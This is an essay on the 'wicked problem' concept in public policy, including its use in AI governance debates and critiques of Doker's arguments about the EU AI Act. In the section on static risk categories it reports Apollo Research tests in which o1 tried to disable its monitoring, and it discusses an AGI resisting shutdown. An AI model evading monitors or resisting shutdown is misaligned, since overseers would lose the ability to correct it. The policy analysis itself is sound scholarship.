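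| **Neither known** | Cognitively complex: study the problem before choosing a remedy | Wicked: work out jointly what the problem is, and expect to revise the answer | Very wicked: mediate between the parties while taking only provisional steps |

Distinguishing political from analytical complexity is more useful than a bare "wicked" label because it helps a minister choose a response. Another research programme will probably not help with a politically complex problem, and mediation is probably a waste of time if the problem is analytically complex.

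### A freeway and climate change

A new urban freeway is one of Head's own examples. Engineers can specify the road and control its costs, but many people will contest both the purpose and the method. The freeway clearly belongs in the right-hand column, but its row depends on how the problem is posed. If the government has decided to build a road from one suburb to another, both the problem and the solution are known, so the project is politically complex and the remaining work is bargaining over the route and compensation. If the government wants to reduce congestion, the solution is not known, because new roads tend to fill up. The problem is then wicked, and the government should try several remedies, perhaps including a charge on drivers, before committing to the road.

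Climate change is also in the right-hand column. Head described it in 2008 as a series of linked problems with effects from the local to the global level. Governments, companies and citizens disagreed about who should change their behaviour, how fast, and who should pay. He also noted that a growing scientific consensus had persuaded large parts of industry that major changes were necessary. That suggests climate change belongs in the middle row, where the problem is known but the solution is not, which would make it wicked but not very wicked. Someone could still argue that the solution is also known, since burning much less fossil fuel would solve the problem. Climate change would then be politically complex, and governments would need to bargain over costs more than experiment with policies.

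Positions on the grid also change over time. Roberts (2018), in *Wicked Problem Territory and the Design Strategy*, traces the history of tobacco, which people once regarded as a ceremonial custom or a way to relax. When researchers warned of its dangers, a conflict began over the research, the nature of the problem and the possible remedies. The evidence eventually convinced people that tobacco was a health problem, and they then argued about whether to ban it, tax it or print warnings on the packets. A scale can describe this history, which a fixed division into wicked and tame problems cannot do well.

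### What policy studies can add

*Forty years of wicked problems literature* (Head, 2019) argues that the concept has suffered from being isolated from other research on public policy. Rittel and Webber explained why scientific planning would fail but gave no clear and coherent account of how to do better. They suggested only that a wide range of people should argue about the problem until a shared picture of it emerged. Later writers treated wicked problems as a special category that required special collaborative processes. The literature grew quickly, but often without using what policy scholars were learning about difficult problems in general.

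Head wants work on wicked problems to draw on other policy research. Research on framing, for example, shows how the description of a problem favours one remedy over another. People who think poverty comes from a lack of skill or motivation will propose training, while those who blame the economic system will propose income support and employment programmes. Research on policy design covers causes, goals and the choice of instruments. Researchers who study capacity examine whether a government has the skills to plan, coordinate and evaluate what it proposes, and those who study implementation compare how the same policy fares under different institutions. Head also uses research on crises to explain why governments neglect slow ones. Leaders discount future harm, other priorities seem more urgent, and prevention costs money now.

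Head makes a good case for using this research, but a weaker one for keeping the word "wicked". A ministry could study how poverty is framed and its own capacity to act without calling poverty wicked. In 2008 Head doubted that the label would readily help anyone solve a problem, although he thought it might spread understanding of the available strategies.

Head reports that Hoppe and his colleagues, who trace intractability to politics rather than to the problem itself, object that a sliding scale does not rescue the concept of wickedness. Yet *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* also uses a scale, replacing wickedness with higher and lower levels of "problematicity". Head's grid gives one of its two dimensions to the people involved, so the remaining disagreement is about whether the other dimension should go to the problem itself, and about which word to use. Head has the better case on the dimension,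 because people can agree about everything else and still not know the remedy.

Termeer, Dewulf and Biesbroek's assessment of the term in *A critical assessment of the wicked problem concept* (2019) seems fair. They credit the concept with inspiring research in many fields, but find that it has also caused confusion because scholars define and use it in different ways. Head, for example, defined wicked problems by three dimensions in 2008 and by two in his article with Alford. Only one of the nine cells in the 2017 version of the grid, as Roberts lists them, has "wicked" in its name. In Head's 2022 book three do, because two cells that were "conceptually contentious" and "politically turbulent" in 2017 are now simply "wicked".

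### Whether the scale has coding rules

The grid is a small step towards the coding rules Peters wanted, because analysts have fewer and plainer questions to answer than with the ten properties. Two analysts are more likely to agree on whether farmers and water companies have conflicting interests than on whether a water shortage is "essentially unique". But the freeway and climate change could each fit two cells, depending on how an analyst stated the problem and what counted as a solution, and the grid's questions do not settle either point.

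It is also not always clear whose knowledge counts. In ANZSOG's summary, a problem's row depends on what the decision-makers know, so the same problem might be in the bottom row for a new minister and the middle row for the minister's officials. The 2008 scale is similarly unclear because Head gives no thresholds for telling moderate divergence from high.

Roberts, who teaches at the US Naval Postgraduate School, sees another problem with the columns. They combine at least three separate things: how willing people are to cooperate, how knowledge is distributed among them, and whether their values and interests conflict. These can vary independently. Suppose a government wants to build a prison, and every town knows the full plans but none wants it nearby. Interests conflict, but knowledge is not fragmented. The prison belongs in the right-hand column under the wording in Head's book, but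 ANZSOG's summary reserves that column for cases where both knowledge and interests are fragmented, so it has no column for the prison.

Roberts would separate conflict over the definition of the problem from conflict over the solution. This produces four types, including one the grid lacks, in which people agree on the solution but not on the problem. Her version has a cleaner structure, but an analyst would still have to decide how much conflict counts as high. She also argues that if people cannot agree on what the problem is, a scholar who announces that "poverty is a wicked problem" has already chosen one side's name for it.

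Alford and Head's article also goes beyond broad categories to specific conditions. ANZSOG lists six that make a problem more likely to be wicked, and says "several" should be present: technical difficulty, unknowable causes or solutions, scattered knowledge, framing that draws too much or too little attention to some of that knowledge, conflicting interests, and a distribution of power that lets strong parties overwhelm weak ones. As a definition, the list has the same problem as the ten properties. If each condition is either present or absent, there are 64 combinations, of which 42 contain at least three conditions and 22 at least four, so how many count as wicked depends heavily on what "several" means. The list works better as a diagnostic checklist, because an official who finds that knowledge is scattered has learned something useful whether or not the problem counts as wicked.

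The newest work in this line, *Beyond 'wicked problems'* (2026), by three researchers at the Dutch research organisation TNO, reviews 25 typologies. It finds that they repeatedly distinguish the complexity of a system from the divergence among the people involved, although many neglect the system. It recommends replacing the single label with a profile of each problem, with separate entries for such things as feedback, knowledge, values and power. An energy problem might be difficult mainly because of grid congestion, which calls for modelling, while a planning dispute might be mainly about conflicting values, which calls for dialogue.

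ANZSOG's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) uses COVID-19 to illustrate the simplest way of measuring wickedness by degree. Delivering food to vulnerable people during a lockdown was a fairly tame task. Allocating hospital resources was complex but not very contested, and rules on remote work were contested but not very complex. Only protecting mental health was both complex and contested. The pandemic as a whole therefore fits no single type that a government could use to decide what to do.

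A profile avoids the question of how many conditions make a problem wicked, but each entry still needs a scoring rule. Degrees of wickedness do not yet meet Peters's demand, since the dimensions are still vague. They are some progress, though, because researchers can test a dimension such as conflict of interest more easily than a phrase such as "no stopping rule". Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same files on twenty policy problems, have the groups score each problem separately, and see how often the scores agree.

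### Progress as the standard of success

The reformers also want to change what counts as success. Alford and Head argue that calling for a wicked problem to be "solved" sets an impossible and perhaps unnecessary standard, and that governments should aim for improvement or better management. Head (2022) makes the same point about domestic violence and climate change in *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems*. This is sensible, because a programme that halves the number of assaults does a great deal of good even if it does not end domestic violence.

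But a government could claim that a problem was "better managed" under nearly any policy that had not ended in disaster. Head acknowledged in 2019 that scholars need to do more work on how to measure success and failure on complex and wicked problems, and on how to help practitioners compare ways of managing them.

His account of policy towards Indigenous Australians shows why this is difficult even with good data. In 2002 Australian governments agreed to jointly monitor the gaps in health, education and quality of life. The Productivity Commission, a government advisory body, developed a framework with indicators such as life expectancy, school retention and imprisonment. Some critics argued that Indigenous people would be better off if they joined the mainstream economy, even if that meant leaving remote communities. Others thought this amounted to cultural assimilation, and that ties to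 traditional country were essential to people's well-being. Head observed that the progress reports could neither confirm nor refute either position.

The indicators were still worth having. If life expectancy had not risen after ten years, everyone could have seen that the policies in force were not working well enough. But the indicators could not have shown which policy deserved the credit for an improvement, because both camps could have claimed it. That would have required comparing places that followed different policies, and Head reports that rigorous trials across communities had not been feasible and that governments had withheld the results of some pilot schemes.

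### What small projects leave out

Head warns governments against dividing wicked problems into parts small enough to measure. He understands why they do it, since small projects make it easier to assign roles and responsibilities, but the wider context can get lost. He doubts that anyone can tame a wicked problem by breaking it into elements and reassembling them as small projects. Churchman made much the same complaint about operations research in 1967.

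Politics encourages the habit because ministers like to fund visible things, such as a road, a building or extra nurses and police in remote places, and budget rules favour separate items that officials can count. Head calls this "cherry-picking" and thinks it can be a useful way to cope, as long as people remember that other parts of the problem still need attention.

The warning matters for anyone who asks for specific proposals. A plan to send ten police officers to a remote town names an actor and a mechanism, and the number of reported assaults is an obvious test. But the plan could pass while unemployment and poor housing in the town got worse, and it might contribute to the decline if the money came from the housing budget. Requiring an actor, a mechanism and a success test can therefore favor a narrow plan over a better one that is harder to describe.

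Even so, the reformers cannot object to dividing problems in itself. Head himself says that analysts who identify particular kinds of complexity can match interventions to different parts of a problem, and in 2019 he saw a use for pilot programmes with quick evaluations, so long as governments guard against harm elsewhere in the system. He objects to losing sight of the rest of the problem. In his 2008 article he expected short-term measures to achieve little in the long run unless governments also collected baseline data on the wider issue and evaluated current and earlier interventions. In the remote town, officials would have to record employment, housing and school attendance before the police arrived, and check them again afterwards along with the number of assaults.

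## The case for calling AI governance a wicked problem

Head and the other reformers want scholars to say how wicked a problem is and in what respect. Writers who apply the label to AI more often go back to the 1973 list. Gruetzemacher (2018) described AI strategy and policy as a wicked problem made up of many distinct but intertwined problems. He thought the most important was policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people at most kinds of intellectual work. *Position* is closer to Head's approach because it tells AI researchers to assess how wicked their problem is before choosing a method.

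The main text making this case is *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (2025) by Yeliz Figen Doker, a legal scholar at the European University Institute. Doker argues that AGI has all ten properties of a wicked problem and that existing law is therefore unsuited to it. She wrote that nobody had yet applied the theory to AGI, but Gruetzemacher had begun to do so seven years earlier.

### Three mistakes the label might prevent

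People who call AI governance wicked want governments to avoid writing fixed rules for a technology that keeps changing. A law has to define what it covers, and experts don't agree on what "general intelligence" means even in people. A definition based on today's systems may also fail to cover those built next year.

They also warn against treating a conflict of values as an engineering task. Engineers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems follow human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026) objects in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this description leaves out whose values should count. Doker's example is the Moral Machine experiment, in which MIT researchers asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. The preference for saving younger people over older ones varied greatly by region. Engineers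 could build a car that follows either preference, but somebody has to choose between them.

Finally, governments might put off acting until they have a complete solution. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no such solution is coming. He thinks verifying a property of a model cannot make AI safe once and for all, because harm also arises from interactions among many people and machines. Doker, who holds a similar view, argues that regulators who wait for a comprehensive framework will fail, so they should accept imperfect measures and start before AGI exists. She uses the "wicked problem" label to urge governments to hurry, though some critics fear it encourages them to give up.

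### Why static risk categories might fail

Doker mainly criticizes the European Union's AI Act, which treats AI systems largely as products and sorts many of them by their intended purpose. Software that screens job applicants, for example, counts as high-risk, and the law can list what its maker must check. This works as long as a regulator can know the software's purpose in advance.

AGI would not have a single use. The same system might screen job applicants and trade shares. It might also change after release, because people modify it or because it improves itself, so a category that fitted it at first could soon be wrong.

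Doker also doubts that the controls attached to the categories would work. The Act requires high-risk systems to have human oversight, including a stop button, but a sufficiently capable system might resist being stopped. She cites tests in which Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs. In 5% of the cases where that goal conflicted with others, the model tried to disable the mechanisms monitoring it.

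This is a good argument against rules that depend on intended purpose, but a weaker one against fixed rules in general. The Act also covers "general-purpose" models, and the definition Doker quotes depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, regardless of how its developer brings it to market. Legislators can also write other rules that do not depend on purpose. For example, a duty to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days would apply to both a chatbot and AGI, and would still apply if the chatbot learned to trade shares.

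### What Doker recommends

Doker writes that her study "does not aim to provide definitive answers", which she considers consistent with the concept of a wicked problem. This is reasonable, but a provisional recommendation can still be specific about who should do what. The table shows how far each of the four main recommendations in her conclusion answers the three questions about actor, mechanism and success test.

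| Recommendation | Who acts? | By what mechanism? | How would anyone know it worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes before AGI | "Policy-makers" in general | Regulators gain experience while AI is still limited | No test |
| Oversight mechanisms | Nobody named | None given | No test |
| International collaboration | Regulators in different countries | Coordination prevents a patchwork of conflicting rules | No test, though one could count the conflicts |
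| Frameworks that evolve with AGI | "Policy-makers" in general | Regulators keep reassessing and adjusting the rules | No test |

A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. This recommendation would be the easiest to complete. The AI Act already provides for sandboxes, so the national authorities that run them could carry it out. They might admit AI agents that can spend money on a user's behalf, and count the serious faults they found that the developers had missed. Doker doesn't say what regulators should try out, which matters because she also argues that AGI would differ fundamentally from existing systems. If so, experience with existing systems could mislead regulators.

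The call for oversight mechanisms is the vaguest of the four. Doker argues that a stop button may not work on AGI, and therefore needs to say what kind of oversight would work.

International collaboration has a clearer purpose, which is to keep companies from moving to the country with the weakest rules. But a count of conflicting rules would measure agreement rather than safety, since every country could adopt the same bad rule.

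The advice that frameworks should evolve comes closest to being unfalsifiable, because any change to the rules would satisfy it, including one that weakened them. Doker blames lobbying for obstructing coherent AI regulation, and companies that can obstruct a new law can presumably also press for changes to a flexible one. She would need to say what evidence should trigger a change and in which direction.

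Her doctoral thesis of January 2026 is more specific. According to the university's summary, EUI's *The Wicked Nature of Artificial General Intelligence*, she now wants mandatory legal controls together with a form of machine ethics called WREL. Under this model, an AI system would develop ethical judgment from experience, as in the educational theorist David Kolb's account of learning. It would also have to reconcile its judgments with general principles, a method the philosopher John Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium. Engineers could at least try to build this, and critics could question it by asking, for instance, how to tell a system with good judgment from one that had learned to give its examiners the answers they like.

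### The same label for different problems

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) applied the label more narrowly, to the deployment of AI assistants that act for their users. They were concerned about how large numbers of assistants might affect cooperation between people. For example, if people with assistants find it easier to arrange meetings with each other, people without them may be left out. This could happen even if each assistant serves its own user well.

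Gabriel and colleagues concluded that people should be sceptical of safety claims made before release, because small experiments cannot reproduce the effects on a whole society. They argued that researchers should monitor those effects continuously, including the effects on people who don't use assistants. Independent regulators might also need the power to make a developer "roll back" a deployment, much as aircraft manufacturers have to recall faulty products. This proposal comes close to answering all three questions. A regulator would act by ordering the product's withdrawal, and monitoring could show whether the harm then declined. They left open which measurements should trigger a recall.

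Gurumurthy and Chami (2019) gave a quite different diagnosis in *The Wicked Problem of AI Governance*, written for the India office of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. They thought the trouble was that a few corporations, mostly in rich countries, control the data used to build AI. For instance, a large agricultural company that collects data on soil and climate can use it to manipulate seed and fertiliser markets at the expense of small farmers.

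Gurumurthy and Chami's remedies are far more definite than Doker's. A binding international agreement would recognise each country's right to data collected on its territory. Companies above a set market share would have to share data with competitors, and governments would build public AI systems for health and education. States are the actors, and the mechanism is access to data, which would let poorer countries develop their own AI. Gurumurthy and Chami don't say how to measure success, but they cite a forecast that developing countries would receive only 11% of the more than $15 trillion that AI was expected to add to the world economy by 2030. A rise in that share would be an obvious sign of progress.

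They use "wicked" only in their paper's title, in repetitions of that title, and in the last sentence, where it describes development rather than AI. They also want binding rules, while Doker wants flexible ones. A reader who knew only that all these writers considered AI governance wicked could not guess what any of them would do about it.

Corbin, Bearman and colleagues (2025) also apply the label to university assessment in *The wicked problem of AI and assessment*. They interviewed 20 course leaders at a large Australian university about assessing students who can use AI to write essays, and the answers conflicted. One teacher thought students should learn to use AI because they would need it at work, and another called the result "cheap learning". A third let students choose between a version of an assignment with AI and one without, and found that this meant marking two assignments.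 Corbin and colleagues concluded that the challenge has all ten properties of a wicked problem, and that universities should give teachers permission to compromise, diverge and iterate.

The interviews are good evidence that these teachers disagreed and were struggling, but weaker evidence that the problem is wicked. The researchers chose teachers who were likely to think there was a problem, then sorted their answers under the ten headings. It is unclear what answer would have counted against any of the headings. Peters asked for coding rules so that a study like this could find that a problem is not wicked.

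### One shot or many attempts

Doker, Gabriel and colleagues, and Corbin and colleagues all cite Rittel and Webber and conclude that people should proceed by repeated attempts, making corrections in between. *AI and Assessment*, a workshop report on AI in education, similarly describes AI integration as a wicked problem that requires experimentation and correction over time. But Rittel and Webber ruled out learning by trial and error, because they thought every attempt at a wicked problem was a "one-shot operation".

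Rittel and Webber used education as one of their examples, writing that the effects of an experimental curriculum follow the pupils into their adult lives. They held that planners have no right to be wrong. But Corbin and colleagues tell teachers that missteps and course corrections "are not failures", in a passage that Carrigan quotes with approval in *There is no solution to the AI and assessment problem*. A university can drop a bad exam format after a year, but that doesn't help the students who have already graduated without learning much.

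Doker's article stresses that each intervention is irreversible, yet recommends that regulators continually recalibrate their strategies. She describes the omission of AGI from the AI Act as a one-off decision with lasting effects, partly because other countries copy European law, as a Turkish bill did in 2024. But European and Turkish legislators can amend their laws, and there would be little point in recommending frameworks that evolve if they could not.

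A closer reading of the 1973 article resolves some of the conflict. Rittel and Webber did want people to revise their ideas by arguing about them. People can change a plan many times while discussing it, with little harm to anyone else. The difficulty comes once they carry it out, which is when Gabriel and colleagues expect to collect much of their feedback.

Rittel and Webber also made their warning conditional, saying that every trial counts "whenever actions are effectively irreversible" and the consequences last a long time. They believed that virtually all public programmes met this condition, which is probably an exaggeration. Their argument does not apply where an action is easy to reverse, so the two positions are compatible if small trials are reversible and full deployment is not.

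Doker's example of the reversible kind is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released in March 2016 that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users fed it racist messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft soon shut it down. The episode was embarrassing but contained, and other developers could learn from it. Doker argues that an AGI in Tay's place might have spread its messages much further and resisted shutdown.

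Reversibility depends on how an AI system is deployed as well as on the system itself. Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system decide claims in one town for six months and keeps its caseworkers on the payroll. If the system makes too many mistakes, the caseworkers can take over again and the agency can compensate the people wrongly refused. If the agency instead introduces the system across the country and dismisses the caseworkers, going back could take years.

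But a trial has to be informative as well as reversible. The trial in one town could show how often the system wrongly refuses a claim, but not whether a government that no longer needs caseworkers becomes less responsive to its citizens, which is the kind of harm that writers on gradual disempowerment fear. Gabriel and colleagues' doubts about small experiments apply here. The more a deployment would reveal about structural risk, the harder it may be to reverse, perhaps to the point of being impossible.

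A trial that finds no danger is reassuring only if it was likely to reveal one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance a system would do lasting damage if everyone used it. If a trial would reveal the danger 60% of the time when it exists, and never raises a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4%. If the trial would reveal the danger only 5% of the time, finding nothing leaves the chance at about 9.5%. The second trial is hardly better than none, and it could do harm if officials treated its result as proof of safety.

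Small steps that each look like a modest improvement can also together close off other options and become irreversible. Rittel and Webber made this point about computers. An organisation that computerises one administrative process may save money, but its structure then becomes harder to change, because the new system reinforces it and the people who control the information gain power.

Gabriel and colleagues describe a related danger to cooperation. A small change in conditions may tip a society from cooperation into distrust, and restoring cooperation may then take a much larger change in the other direction. Removing the product that caused the original change would not be enough, which limits what a power to roll back deployments can achieve.

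People can sometimes design a process to be easier to reverse. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped wipe about a trillion dollars off the value of US shares in 15 minutes. A "circuit breaker" then paused trading, and prices recovered most of the loss within another 20 minutes. Gabriel and colleagues suggest looking for similar mechanisms for AI assistants. The stock market is an unusually favourable case, because an exchange can halt trading at once and prices show immediately whether the halt has worked, while nobody has an equivalent way to halt changes in the job market or in public trust.

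If a regulator accepts that small trials are reversible and full deployment is not, iteration is good advice only for the early stages. The regulator would need a fixed requirement before any irreversible step, such as dismissing the last caseworkers. Rittel and Webber's warning therefore supports fixed rules where mistakes would last, although AI writers usually cite it in favour of flexible ones.

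### What the label adds to the recommendations

Other writers make much the same recommendations without relying on the ten properties. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) proposes that policymakers should be able to act early, respond quickly to changing conditions and set risk thresholds suited to complex systems. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends "stewardship" in place of control, and warns that it may be too late to correct harm by the time it becomes visible.

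The argument for acting early predates both papers. Doker mentions the Collingridge dilemma, as do Gabriel and colleagues. The dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change when it is new and people know least about its effects, and by the time they know the effects, it has become hard to change. This is a sufficient reason for governments to start before AGI arrives, and it does not depend on calling AI a wicked problem.

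Rittel and Webber's account of wicked problems even gives a reason not to draw general advice from the label. They denied that planners could develop principles of solution to fit a whole class of wicked problems, because each might have some feature that overrides its similarities with the others. They warned a city building a subway against simply copying San Francisco's. On that view, it is a mistake to argue that AI needs adaptive governance because governing it is a wicked problem, since that prescribes one remedy for the whole class. Doker's sandboxes and Gabriel and colleagues' product recalls are also borrowed from other fields.

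Borrowing lessons from other fields is probably sensible, and the claim that AI governance is a unique problem should be dropped. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) grants that AI differs from earlier technologies in its capabilities, scale and speed, but argues that people have long experience of intervening in complex systems such as ecosystems, economies and cities. The paper draws its own lessons from a project on student dropout at an Argentine university. Some of those lessons may not apply to AGI, but a regulator can check each one, which they would have no reason to do if they believed the problem was unique.

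The label is most useful for changing what people expect. Corbin and colleagues observe that many universities look for a correct answer, such as software that detects AI-written essays, and that teachers take the blame when that answer fails. Telling a vice-chancellor that the problem is wicked may relieve some of the pressure on teachers.

The "wicked problem" label does not help the teachers decide whether a new assessment is better than the old one. When the interviewers asked one teacher how to tell, the teacher answered, "You can't". That seems too pessimistic. The university could interview a random sample of students a month after they hand in their essays and see how many can still explain what they wrote. This would show which version of the assignment had taught them more, though it would not settle whether students ought to use AI.

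## Whether the label leads to inaction and advice that cannot be tested

Critics of the "wicked problem" label fear that it may lead governments to stop trying to find out whether one policy is better than another. They make three different charges, which they often fail to separate. Some say the label gives officials an excuse to do nothing. Others say it leads governments to promise solutions they cannot deliver. The third charge is that it protects advice from refutation, since an adviser can always reply that wicked problems have no final test.

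Each of these charges needs its own evidence, and two of them attribute opposite effects to the label. An official who uses it as an excuse wants people to believe that the problem has no solution, while a government that overpromises wants them to believe that it has one. The same government might do both, by pledging to end homelessness before an election and calling it intractable afterwards, but a critic who blames the label for both effects needs to explain when to expect each.

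### Who says the label is an excuse

The argument that the label leads to inaction is usually brief. No politician wants to spend time and money on a problem that may be insurmountable, so a problem called wicked may drop off the agenda. Lönngren and van Poeck found two versions of this charge in the literature. They attribute to Grint, Peters, and Turnbull and Hoppe the view that people use the term rhetorically, for instance to excuse a failure to deal with a problem, and to Noordegraaf and colleagues and Termeer and colleagues the view that the label may cause paralysis. These claims differ because an excuse comes after a failure, while paralysis can stop someone who sincerely wants to act.

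Some of the works behind these citations are mainly about something else. In his 2017 article, Peters warned scholars not to use the existence of difficult problems as an "excuse" for stretching the concept. He worried that governments would promise too much. Other writers credit Peters and Tarpey with the claim that the label leads to inaction, but the survey in *Are wicked problems really so wicked?* measured how experts perceive policy problems, so it could not show what governments do after someone calls a problem wicked.

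In *Weaknesses of wickedness*, Noordegraaf, Douglas and colleagues (2019) make three main criticisms of the theory: it leaves out people's daily experience, romanticises collaboration and learning, and does not make clear what managers and professionals should do. Paralysis is not one of these criticisms. An official who doesn't know what to do may well do nothing, but that claim needs its own evidence.

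Alford and Head's objection comes closer to the charge. In ANZSOG's summary, they object that people who see a problem as one intractable mass don't know where to begin and count modest progress as failure. This describes people who are trying to act but are confused and discouraged, rather than officials looking for an excuse not to act.

Termeer and Dewulf (2018), in *A small wins framework*, suggest how the discouragement might arise. They describe a paradox in evaluating policies on wicked problems: evaluators have to judge solutions to problems that have no solution, and more effort might always turn up a better response. Ambitious policymakers may become frustrated because they never learn whether they are doing well. They propose that evaluators look for "small wins", so that the people involved feel energised instead of paralysed. If they are right, the discouragement comes more from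 a lack of feedback than from the word "wicked", and a good test of progress would help with both paralysis and untestable advice.

The label might also produce too much activity. Bacchi, who studies how policies represent problems, discusses Marlon Barbehön's argument that people treat wicked problems as naturally complex and urgent. Since nobody can solve them, officials manage them through an endless series of decisions, and the sense of urgency can lead to quick fixes, sometimes at the expense of democratic procedure. Barbehön also thinks that problems labeled "tame" become routine and escape criticism. Whether the "wicked" label does harm therefore depends on what would have happened to the same problem under another label.

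### Promises that governments cannot keep

Peters mainly criticized overpromising. He pointed out that decades of work on poverty and crime had reduced these problems without solving them, and that inequality had in some respects become worse. If a government promises to solve such a problem and doesn't, it still has to show the public something.

McConnell, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, studies what governments do in that position. He says a government is in a "policy trap" when people expect more of it than it can achieve. The least risky way out is often a "placebo policy", which shows that the government is doing something but does not address the deeper causes of the problem. His main case is the British Labour government's appointment of a "Drugs Tsar" in 1998.

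McConnell's account explains how overpromising and inaction might go together, because high expectations create the trap and the government escapes it by appearing to act. It also shows why naming an actor is not enough. Journalists can question a drugs tsar, but the appointment reduces drug use only if the tsar has the authority to change something that affects it. McConnell examined one appointment in detail, so his study shows that the pattern is plausible but not how common it is. Voters can also expect too much of a government without anyone calling drug use wicked, so the pattern does not depend on the label.

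Scholars also overpromise. Noordegraaf and colleagues think wickedness theory became popular partly because it connects uncertain, political problems with hopeful strategies for strengthening networks, trust and learning. The papers that Lönngren and van Poeck reviewed fit this description. Of the 55 papers, 32 used the concept to support an alternative approach of some kind, and only one used it mainly to lower expectations. That paper warned that adaptive management is no panacea and suits only problems where both uncertainty and the ability to control the outcome are high. These are academic papers, and a minister might use the label quite differently, but they give little evidence that people mostly use it as a reason to give up.

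Collaboration is the most common of the hopeful remedies. *Governance without we. Wicked Problems and Collaborative Governance*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, calls this advice inconsistent. A problem is wicked because the parties disagree about the facts and about what they want, but people who recommend collaborative governance assume that the parties will eventually agree.

The same article explains why the research can make collaboration look better than it is. Suppose 100 groups try to agree on a joint water-use policy, and 80 break up without one. A researcher who searches for joint policies will find only the other 20, and will probably notice that their members trusted one another and shared a view of the problem. The researcher may then conclude that collaboration works, even though it usually failed. A fair study would have to select groups before they begin collaborating.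 Grint, who had helped popularise the link between wicked problems and collaborative leadership, later asked whether such leadership is as common and effective as some of its supporters claim.

### "No ultimate test" does not mean "no test"

Arrhenius and Roussos come close to charging that the label protects advice from refutation. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, they think the label has no clear conditions for its use and no clear consequences for research or policy action. If nothing in particular follows from calling a problem wicked, no later event can show that the description was wrong. This criticism and the charge that the label discourages people can both be true, because the word may still affect how people feel about a problem.

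An adviser might defend vague advice by citing Rittel and Webber's fourth property, that no test can conclusively show whether a solution worked, because it keeps having consequences. For example, a law that requires companies to retrain the workers they replace with AI might seem after ten years to have rescued a region, and after thirty to have kept people in a dying trade.

Some predictions about the law can still be tested. Its supporters presumably expect companies to offer courses, workers to take them, and those workers then to find jobs. Setting a date for each step makes it testable. If companies have offered no courses after two years, the law is not working as its supporters said it would, whatever happens in year thirty.

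An intermediate test can show that a proposal is failing, but it cannot prove that the proposal was right. If a mechanism implies that some outcome will occur by a certain date and it does not, the account of the mechanism is wrong or incomplete. If the outcome does occur, the policy may still be doing harm that nobody thought to measure. Intermediate tests are therefore consistent with the absence of an ultimate test.

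Advice cannot fail even in this way if the adviser makes no claim about any step. Suppose a government runs a pilot scheme in several towns to help office workers who have lost their jobs to AI. One adviser says the scheme needs to be adaptive. Another proposes a wage subsidy and predicts that after two years the share of these workers with a new job will be at least five percentage points higher than in similar towns without the scheme.

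| Result after two years, compared with similar towns | What the first adviser can say | What the second adviser must say |
|---|---|---|
| Eight points higher | Adaptation is working, so continue | The prediction was right |
| No difference | The scheme needs more adaptation | The prediction was wrong |
| Eight points lower | Conditions have changed, so the scheme needs to adapt faster | The prediction was wrong |

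The first adviser's advice might be good in every row, but the government can't tell from the result, because no result would have counted against the advice. The adviser could fix this by saying in advance which change should follow which result, and which result should end the scheme.

The second adviser might still blame a failure on bad luck, such as a factory closing in one of the pilot towns. That defence could be fair, provided the adviser would also have discounted a success if a new factory had opened. Comparing the pilot towns with other towns accounts for some kinds of bad luck, such as a national recession, which would affect both groups.

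People can explain away any result by saying that a proposal needs more adaptation, more time, more money or more political will, and many who say this have never heard of Rittel and Webber. The label adds a justification that sounds scholarly, because an adviser can cite the fourth property as a reason for not naming any test.

Habits from the software industry encourage the same evasion. Pesch and Vermaas observe that policymakers increasingly present new policies as experiments, pilots and "living labs", much as software companies release unfinished products and improve them using feedback from users. This can lead to a "permanence of beta", in which there is never a final version, and so the policy may never be judged. A real experiment has an end date and a possible result that would count against the policy, and a government could require both of anything it calls a pilot.

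### The planner has no right to be wrong

In the tenth of their ten properties, Rittel and Webber held planners liable for the consequences of what they do, so anyone who cites the list to excuse a failure has to ignore that property. Scientists, by contrast, are not blamed when their hypotheses turn out to be false. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Rittel and Webber described those hypotheses as proposals offered for others to refute.

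The tenth property seems to conflict with the fourth. If no test ever settles whether a solution worked, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a planner was wrong. The two are compatible only if people can judge a planner without an ultimate test, as courts judge surgeons. In a negligence case, a court considers what a competent surgeon could have foreseen and whether this one took reasonable care, without trying to work out every effect of the operation on the rest of the patient's life.

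Holding a planner liable depends on evidence that is limited and tied to a particular date, which people sometimes take the fourth property to rule out. It also depends on knowing who the planner was, and a report addressed only to "stakeholders" leaves that unclear.

Rittel and Webber's tenth property, that planners have no right to be wrong, is a good reply to officials who claim that the theory excuses them, but it could also make inaction more tempting. An official may decide that doing nothing is safest, since people often blame officials more for a scheme that went wrong than for one that nobody started. The principle would discourage this only if it also made planners answerable for what they failed to do. A minister who knew that AI was about to displace thousands of clerks, and could help them, would then have to explain a decision to wait.

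### Whether labels change what officials do

The discussion so far concerns what the label logically permits. There is little research on whether it changes anyone's behaviour. The best-known contribution is by Keith Grint, a British scholar of leadership, who thinks that leaders often choose the label to suit the action they already prefer.

Grint (2005), in *Problems, problems, problems*, began with the invasion of Iraq. Its supporters had justified it with accounts of the situation that proved unsustainable, yet the coalition did not change its strategy. Grint thought conventional theories could not explain this. Those theories hold that good leaders read the situation accurately and choose a response to fit. He proposed that leaders help construct the situation by describing it, often in a way that justifies the kind of authority they already prefer.

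Grint combined Rittel and Webber's distinction between tame and wicked problems with the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's account of why people comply with authority, and added a third type, the critical problem. A leader who calls a problem critical can claim the right to give orders. Managers can apply a known procedure to a tame problem. A wicked problem calls for persuasion, because the leader does not have the answer and needs other people to help find it. One minister might treat a protest outside an oil terminal as a threat to national security, while another treats the same protest as a traffic problem and a third as a dispute about energy policy.

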